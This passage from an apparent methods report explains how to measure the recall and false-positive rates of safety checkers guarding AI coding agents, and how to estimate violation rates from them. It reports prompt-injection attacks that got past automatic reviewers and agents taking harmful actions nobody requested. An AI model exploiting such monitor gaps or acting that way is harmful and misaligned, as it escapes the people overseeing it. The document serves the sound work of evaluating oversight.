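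The same test is more informative about OpenAI's checker. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer on, a 69% reduction. Those rates match 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. Some of the reduction may come from other differences between the two modes, such as what the agent's isolated environment allows. The difference between auto mode's 0% and Codex's 5.83% mostly reflects the underlying models, because their rates without a checker were already 0.09% and 19%.

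Each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times, so the 720 attempts may not be independent, which adds to the uncertainty here too. The 42 successes against Codex could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from five that worked nearly every time. The 95% interval around the 5.83% success rate would be about 4% to 8% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 2% to 14% if there were only 72 independent cases.

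The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode turned on. Some attacks must therefore have succeeded without it, so this test is better evidence that the protection matters.

### People approving actions as they usually do

Human review has no single recall to compare a checker with, because people give some approval requests more attention than others. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?*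 (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found from interviews and a survey that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

Anthropic's tester study measured the habitual kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester saw one permission prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

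The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two cells of the table, which the report used earlier to check capture-recapture, follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
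|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Because both sides judged the same commands, an evaluator can use a paired test, known as McNemar's test. The 137 commands that both blocked and the 110 that both allowed can't show which side is better. Only the 806 disagreements can. If the testers and the classifier were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The expected split would be 403 to 403, with a standard deviation of √806 / 2, or about 14. The actual split was 800 to 6. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is

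z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 794 / 28.4 ≈ 28

Chance almost never produces a value above 4, so it can't explain this result. The difference in recall is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 73 to 78.

With such a large gap, any reasonable test would have led to the same conclusion. Pairing matters more when two checkers are close. Suppose checker A catches 170 of 200 violations (85%) and checker B catches 160 (80%). A test that treats the results as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the two checkers disagree on only 14 violations, and A is right on 12 of them, a paired test gives p ≈ 0.01.

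### What the tester study leaves open

The test treats the 1,053 commands as independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If they saw variations on 30 commands, the classifier's 89% would be based on something closer to 30 independent cases than to 1,053. The gap is so large that auto mode would very probably still do better, but the 89% would be much less certain.

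The setting was also artificial. Testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because they had no code of their own to lose. The study can't separate these effects.

The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier, whose known weakness is judging what the user has permitted. A real user has a large advantage in judging this because they know what they meant. A tester can't use that advantage in an unfamiliar workspace, with a command that is dangerous whatever the user wanted. The gap could be much smaller on a request to clean up old branches, where the danger is picking a colleague's branch.

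The published account gives no false-positive rate for auto mode or the testers in these sessions. This is a serious omission, because a program that blocked half of all commands at random would have caught about half of the dangerous ones and beaten the testers by 36 percentage points. Auto mode probably didn't win by blocking everything, since the March version wrongly flagged only 0.4% of employees' tool calls, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different work. There is no comparable figure for the testers. Ordinary users reject about 3% of prompts, but some of those rejections are justified, and those users are different people doing different tasks.

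Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside group could repeat it fairly cheaply with its own commands, and should also count how often each side blocks the harmless prompts.

The testers' declining attention explains only a small part of the gap, since even early in a session they missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands. A checker that outperforms the testers can also still be unsafe. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

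Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have caught only six more commands, raising recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if they saw only a few prompts, but this study didn't test that.

### How much better people can do

Yan did test something close to it, in a preregistered study with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group, of 34 people, decided on every action. Another, of 44, decided only on the ten actions that a language model had escalated, and the other eight ran automatically.

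| | People decide every action | Model escalates, people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |

People in the first group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. They spent about eight seconds on each action, so they weren't especially careful. But they read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which contained an unrequested action. Their answers varied widely with the kind of action: 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling.

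Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. The assigned task didn't include $12 travel insurance, but a person may approve it because they want it. The study counts this as a failure to block because it defines a violation by the task, not by the user's wishes. This problem matters less in Anthropic's study, where the commands were clearly dangerous.

The second group's results show why the evaluator has to compare whole arrangements, including the people who respond to the checker's flags. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 required ones, giving it a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 27%. But a flag only prompted a person to decide whether to approve the action, and people approved 46% of the unrequested actions they saw. Getting fewer prompts didn't visibly make them more attentive, although a session of 18 actions may be too short to cause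 much fatigue.

Neither study measured careful expert review. An evaluator could measure it by giving security engineers the user's request, access to the workspace and time to investigate, and telling them to look for violations. Comparing their recall with the checker's would show how much the checker misses that a competent person could catch. The engineers would also need to judge harmless actions, because reviewers who expect trouble may block too much. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study doesn't conflict with that advice, because its reviewers were not doing this kind of careful review.

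### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

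At that severity or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. Unlike the tester study, this comparison involved real users with their own code at stake, but it has weaknesses that the tester study avoided.

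Users chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People who turned on auto mode before it was the default may have worked on less sensitive projects or configured their environments more carefully, and either could lower the rate of harm even if the classifier had no effect. But auto mode sessions also tend to be longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to cause harm.

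Counting only flagged sessions also makes the result depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, that 60 in each contain serious unrequested harm, and that the safety systems flag all 60. If they flag 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% (60/950) in manual mode and 2.4% (60/2,500) in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally harmful. Anthropic hasn't published the number of flagged sessions or the total for each mode, so nobody outside the company can check whether this explains the real gap, or calculate an interval for either share.

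The grading adds a smaller uncertainty. The grading model had to judge whether the user had explicitly asked for an action, which is close to the hardest question for auto mode's own classifier. If the grading model has the same difficulty, it might count the same unauthorised actions as authorised, which would make auto mode sessions look safer than they were.

The comparison therefore somewhat supports the tester study's conclusion but can't establish how much harm auto mode prevents. A developer could get a much better estimate by giving randomly chosen accounts a different default and comparing all their sessions, flagged or not, with those of the other accounts. Some users would switch back, but the groups would still be comparable if the analysis kept every account in its original group.

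### Comparing rival checkers at the same false-positive rate

Lowering a checker's threshold raises its recall, so the better of two checkers can look worse if its developer set its threshold to flag fewer cases. A fair comparison uses the same violations and harmless cases for both checkers. The evaluator adjusts each threshold until both checkers flag the same share of harmless cases, say 0.5%, and then compares their recall with the paired test. The evaluator should choose the thresholds using separate cases, so that neither checker benefits from tuning on the test cases.

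No adjustment is necessary if one checker has both the higher recall and the lower false-positive rate. When a checker has no threshold to adjust, the evaluator can estimate what it could at least achieve at a looser setting by adding random flags. If it has recall r and false-positive rate f, and the evaluator also flags a random share s of everything it passes, the two rates become

r + s × (1 − r) and f + s × (1 − f)

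In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) show what can happen without this step. They tested 14 guard models, classifiers that screen text for harmful content, on 79,331 items. They ranked the models by recall, the share of harmful items caught, because they argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. Qwen Guard came first at 84%, while GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 75% of the harmful items and a specialised hate-speech classifier missed 84%.

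The paper reports recall and precision. Since 54.7% of the items are harmful, the false-positive rates follow from those figures:

| Checker | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen Guard, looser setting | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen Guard, stricter setting | 47% | 7% |
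| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% |

A checker that flags everything has perfect recall, so it would be the best checker if only recall mattered. It also beats eight of the 14 models on the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, with a score of 0.71.

Qwen Guard's two rows come from the same model, which can label an item "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted controversial items as unsafe in the main ranking, where Qwen Guard came first. Counting them as safe would have moved it to tenth. With controversial items counted as safe, Qwen Guard has almost the same false-positive rate as GPT-OSS Safeguard, and its recall is 47% against 25%. With them counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 46%. Adding random flags to GPT-OSS Safeguard until it reached the same false-positive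 rate would bring its recall to 56%. Qwen Guard's recall is higher in both comparisons, but by 22 and 28 percentage points rather than the 59 in the published ranking.

The benchmark tests every model on the same cases but doesn't match their false-positive rates. Also, all the safe items, and about 85% of items overall, come from a dataset whose labels depend on whether an automated toxicity scorer scored the text above 0.5. For those items, a "false positive" means only that the guard model disagreed with another checker.

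Hu's *Safety-Flag* reports how often each model misses harmful items and how often it flags harmless ones. It takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and gives every general-purpose model the same prompt. Gemma-2-9B catches 92.5% of the harmful items and Llama-3.1-8B catches 92.3%, but Gemma flags 27% of the harmless items and Llama flags 85%. Comparing only their recall would make these two very different checkers look nearly equal.

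The main comparison doesn't set the models to the same false-positive rate, though two happen to be close. OLMo-2-7B flags 9.8% of harmless items and has a recall of 46%, while GPT-5.4 mini flags 9.7% and has a recall of 81%. Hu also released the models' confidence scores for individual items, so anyone can choose new thresholds for most of the models and compare them at the same false-positive rate. The roughly 700 harmless items would be enough to do this at a rate of 10%, but not at the 0.4% that a coding agent might need, which corresponds to only about three items.

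Rates from *Safety-Flag* also depend on the prompt. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in four of them the model switched from mostly missing harmful content to mostly flagging harmless content, or the reverse. An evaluator should therefore match false-positive rates using the exact prompt each checker will have in live use.

In the October test described earlier, Wu and colleagues came closer to the standard for coding agents. They ran Claude Code with the same agent model and changed only the approval step, which was either auto mode's classifier or Caper, their own system that judges a command by its observed effects. Both approvers used GPT-5.6 Luna.

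| | Auto mode's classifier | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks with harm hidden in a tool** | | |
| Ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Harmful command blocked | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| Harmless twin wrongly blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| **SABER tasks** | | |
| Ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Share of all commands blocked | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| Completed safely | 44.0% | 45.5% |

On the tasks with hidden harm, the comparison meets the standard reasonably well. Caper blocked far more of the harmful commands and no more of the harmless twins, so neither threshold needs adjusting. The false-positive rates are based on only four and two wrongly blocked twins out of 102, and each task ran once, but the difference in recall, nearly 60 points, is too large for these limitations to matter. Auto mode's classifier blocked harmful commands and their twins equally often, so on these tasks it did no better than blocking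 at random.

SABER is a benchmark of 682 ordinary development requests, each of which can lead to a particular harm, such as a leaked credential. It has no matching harmless requests, so Caper and auto mode can't be compared at the same false-positive rate. Caper blocked about 2.5 times the share of commands that auto mode did, and some of its advantage may come from being stricter. The agent still completed about as many tasks safely with Caper as with auto mode, which suggests that the extra blocks didn't obstruct much useful work.

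The comparison with no approval is harder to interpret because the unguarded agent ran in a different agent program. That agent caused harm in 19.7% of SABER tasks and 71.6% of the hidden-harm tasks. Auto mode caused harm in 62.7% of the hidden-harm tasks, which is nine fewer tasks, but its classifier blocked the harmful command in only four. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of program or from chance.

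CARE, a simpler checker, did about as well as auto mode on SABER. It applies fixed rules to the text of a command and asks a language model only about cases the rules can't settle. With CARE, 15.0% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode, and the checking cost almost nothing. But CARE ran in the other agent program, and auto mode was not using its usual model, so these results don't establish whether auto mode's classifier is worth its extra cost over fixed rules. To find out, an evaluator would need to run both inside Claude Code, along with an unguarded agent, and include enough harmless tasks to measure what each one wrongly blocks.

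## Using a checker's error rates to estimate how common violations are

A developer who knows a checker's recall and false-positive rate can estimate the base rate of violations from the share of cases the checker flags, which is available without extra work once the checker is running. The flagged share needs correcting because it includes harmless cases and leaves out the violations that the checker missed. It equals the base rate only if these errors happen to cancel.

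### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A flagged case is either a caught violation or a false flag. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Caught violations make up r × π of all cases, and false flags make up f × (1 − π), so

flagged share = r × π + f × (1 − π) = f + (r − f) × π

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same formula under the name "adjusted count method". It also resamples the labelled cases when calculating intervals, so that the intervals include the uncertainty in the error rates.

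Suppose a checker flags 2% of outputs and has a recall of 60%. The corrected base rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0% |

Above 2%, the formula gives a negative rate, which evaluators usually report as zero. That zero means only that the checker raised no more flags than would be expected from false alarms alone.

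The estimated base rate is much less sensitive to errors in recall than to errors in the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimate is 2.0% if recall is 50% and 1.4% if recall is 70%. An error of ten percentage points in recall therefore changes the estimate by about 0.3 points, while an error of half a point in the false-positive rate changes it by about 0.8. The false-positive rate has more effect because it applies to the harmless cases, which make up about 98% of the traffic.

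Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough is difficult. If the checker flags 10 of 1,000 harmless cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected base rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.4%, even if the flag rate and recall are known exactly. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 harmless cases. When violations are rare, even a small error in the false-positive rate can be larger than the base rate itself. For instance, Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If their recall were 80%, the base rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.06%, depending on how many of those flags were false.

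A developer whose staff review the flags can avoid this problem. Caught violations make up a share of traffic equal to the flagged share times the precision, so

π = flagged share × precision / recall

If reviewers confirm 508 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags in the example, the base rate is between about 1.6% and 1.8%, assuming recall is 60%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about recall.

Correcting for a checker's errors can change a published figure a great deal. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. The model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs. A simulation that adjusted for the errors human reviewers had found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

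The corrected figure also depends on whose labels define an error. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) sorted Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, and its model labelled 23.3% of them educational. Correcting for the model's errors gave 19.5% with the study's final reference labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's labels and 24.0% with the second's. In safety work, raters who miss the same violations as a checker make its recall look too high, so the corrected violation rate is too low.

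### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels instead of error rates. Raters label a small random sample of cases. The checker runs on those cases and on a much larger sample that nobody has labelled. The estimate is then

π ≈ human-labelled rate in the small sample + (flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the small sample)

Suppose raters label 1,000 outputs and find 20 violations, a rate of 2.0%. The checker flags 23 of these outputs (2.3%) but only 2.0% of a million others. The small sample apparently contained slightly more violations, or things that look like them, than the traffic as a whole. The method therefore lowers the raters' estimate by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.7%. If the checker generally flags too much or too little, the error cancels out because it affects both of the checker's flag rates.

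The method needs no separate estimate of recall or the false-positive rate, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the traffic being measured. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against tuning the judge on those cases, because the correction would then underestimate the judge's errors.

The basic method trusts the checker's adjustment fully, even if its flags have little to do with violations. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

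π ≈ human-labelled rate + λ × (flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the small sample)

The best weight for the checker in this example is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.85%. If a checker's flags are unrelated to violations, the best weight is zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels.

How much does the checker add? Arawjo converts its contribution into an equivalent number of human labels:

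effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, when ρ² was 0.4, adding the checker's verdicts was about as useful as having one and a half times as many human labels. When ρ² was below 0.2, the verdicts added almost nothing.

When violations are rare, ρ² is approximately recall times precision. For the checker in this example it is about 0.30, so 1,000 labels combined with the checker's results are equivalent to about 1,400 labels alone. The hypothetical checker from the first section had a recall of 80% but a precision of only 14% in live use, so its ρ² is about 0.11 and 1,000 labels would be equivalent to only about 1,120. A checker can therefore catch most violations and still do little to improve an estimate of how common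 they are.

Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition. That is far too few when violations are rare, because at a base rate of 1.7%, a random sample of 30 contains no violations about 60% of the time.

### Which method gives tighter intervals

Suppose the 1,000 labelled outputs are also the only evidence about the checker's error rates. At a base rate of 1.7%, the approximate 95% margins are:

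| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.7 |

In this case, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the checker. It relies on recall estimated from about 17 violations and a false-positive rate estimated from about 10 false flags, and dividing by their difference, r − f, enlarges the errors.

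Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that part of this ranking holds generally for large samples. When both methods use the same random labelled sample, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. With the best weight, it reaches the smallest variance possible in this setting. In their simulations, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge had a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%.

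They also used language models to predict which of two chatbots people preferred, with human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By the usual approximation, the 40 to 50 human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these weak judges don't seem to have narrowed the intervals at all. The simulations covered base rates from 10% to 90%, so they don't test the methods on rare violations.

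The Rogan–Gladen correction can use error rates from a separate test, an advantage this comparison leaves out. With 1,000 planted violations and 38,000 actions already known to be harmless, the margin in the example would shrink to about ±0.2 points. This helps only if the harmless cases take little work to collect. If people had to rate all 38,000, the developer could have them rate a random sample of live traffic instead, which would give a margin of about ±0.13 points without any checker.

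A developer may also know only bounds on the error rates. Suppose the false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 1% and recall is between 50% and 70%. If the checker flags 2% of outputs, the base rate is between 1.4% and 3.0%, and screening more traffic won't narrow that range.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with human labels. The method looks for the base rate, recall and false-positive rate that best fit the labels and the flags, while keeping recall and the false-positive rate within set ranges. In a test that estimated how often a model gave unsafe responses, its mean squared error was around 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, and about 30% lower when the researchers also grouped the cases by the judge's confidence. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by only about 5% and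 16%.

Bounds on the checker's error rates can also make the estimate worse. Shen and colleagues proved that fixing the error rates at wrong values leaves a bias that doesn't disappear however much data the evaluator collects, so the intervals keep narrowing around a wrong answer. When violations are rare, most of this risk comes from the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1.7%, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate causes about 58 times as much bias as the same error in recall. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues calculated the bounds from the human labels, so the bounds were looser when labels were scarce.

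### Error rates measured somewhere else

Using a checker's error rates from a separate test assumes that they also hold on the traffic being measured. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had to make this assumption when they compared human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs made the same criticism. On a test set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

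| Who wrote the two comments | Matches reported by the judge | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The test set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues assumed that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". The corrected rate for human reviewers is sensitive to it. That rate would be 5.7% if the judge had wrongly matched one of the 94 pairs instead of three, and zero if it had wrongly matched six. The conclusion that AI reviewers overlap more than human ones is much safer, because the gap is large with or without the correction.

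*LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (2026) estimates how many scientific papers language models have written, and it measured false positives without raters. It treated papers from 2020 to 2022 as human-written, counted any that the detector flagged as false positives, and applied the resulting rate to papers from 2023 to 2025. That assumes human writing didn't change in ways that affect the detector. The study also assumed that the detector caught every machine-written paper. If it caught only 70%, the true share would be at least 1.4 times the estimate. Developers of coding agents have no comparable period in which they know that no violations occurred.

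Reusing error rates is particularly risky when comparing two AI models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction made the estimate worse because the judge was much poorer at grading Gemma, where r − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

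With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction if its labels come from a different model, so changing the formula doesn't remove the assumption that the checker's error rates are the same for both models. A developer who puts a new model behind a coding agent and keeps using the checker's old error rates takes the same risk.

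Correction is also necessary when the judge agrees well with human raters. In one of Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests based on a judge with a kappa of 0.81 found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A checker's error rates may vary even between prompts in a single study. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then used an automatic scorer to flag answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% across six ways of prompting the models. Each rate comes from only 20 to 38 acceptable answers, and a statistical test couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the variation.

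Correcting for the checker's errors separately for each prompt didn't give a usable result. For one pair of prompts, the corrected difference in unsupported claims was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20. Rating matched answers to both prompts directly gave a difference of 7 points, with an interval from 2 to 12. The raters were language models, so even the direct figure may differ from what human raters would find.

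A developer could test whether a checker's error rates transfer to live traffic by having people rate a random sample of that traffic. But the developer could instead use those labels for prediction-powered inference, which doesn't assume that the rates transfer.

### When correction fails outright

The gate in the ordering-agent study flagged none of 100 conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is 0 − f, where f is the false-positive rate, so the corrected rate can't be above zero. The gate didn't use the judge's findings, so its recall and false-positive rate were both zero for defects that only the judge could detect. The formula gives 0/0 for those defects because the gate would have flagged nothing whether none or all of the conversations had one.

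If a checker's recall is known, a lack of flags puts an upper limit on the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate with no flags can't set any limit without human data, which is right for their gate but too strong as a general rule. If the gate had a recall of 20% per conversation, the formula 3 / (n × r) from the section on live traffic would give an upper limit of 15%.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a gate with a recall of 18% to 22% and a false-positive rate of up to 5% flagged 10% of conversations, the true violation rate would be between 29% and 56%. They offer this only as an illustration, since nobody measured the gate's false-positive rate, and if that rate were 10%, the corrected violation rate would be zero. The calculation also mixes units, because recall is a share of recurring problems and the flagged rate is a share of conversations.

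Correction also fails when a checker flags violations and harmless cases equally often, because r − f is then zero and the flagged share stays the same however many cases are violations. In the October test by Wu and colleagues, auto mode's classifier flagged the two equally often on commands with hidden harm.

Prediction-powered inference still works in both situations, but the checker doesn't improve the estimate. A gate that flags nothing has a flagged share of zero in both the small and large samples, so the estimate equals the human-labelled rate.
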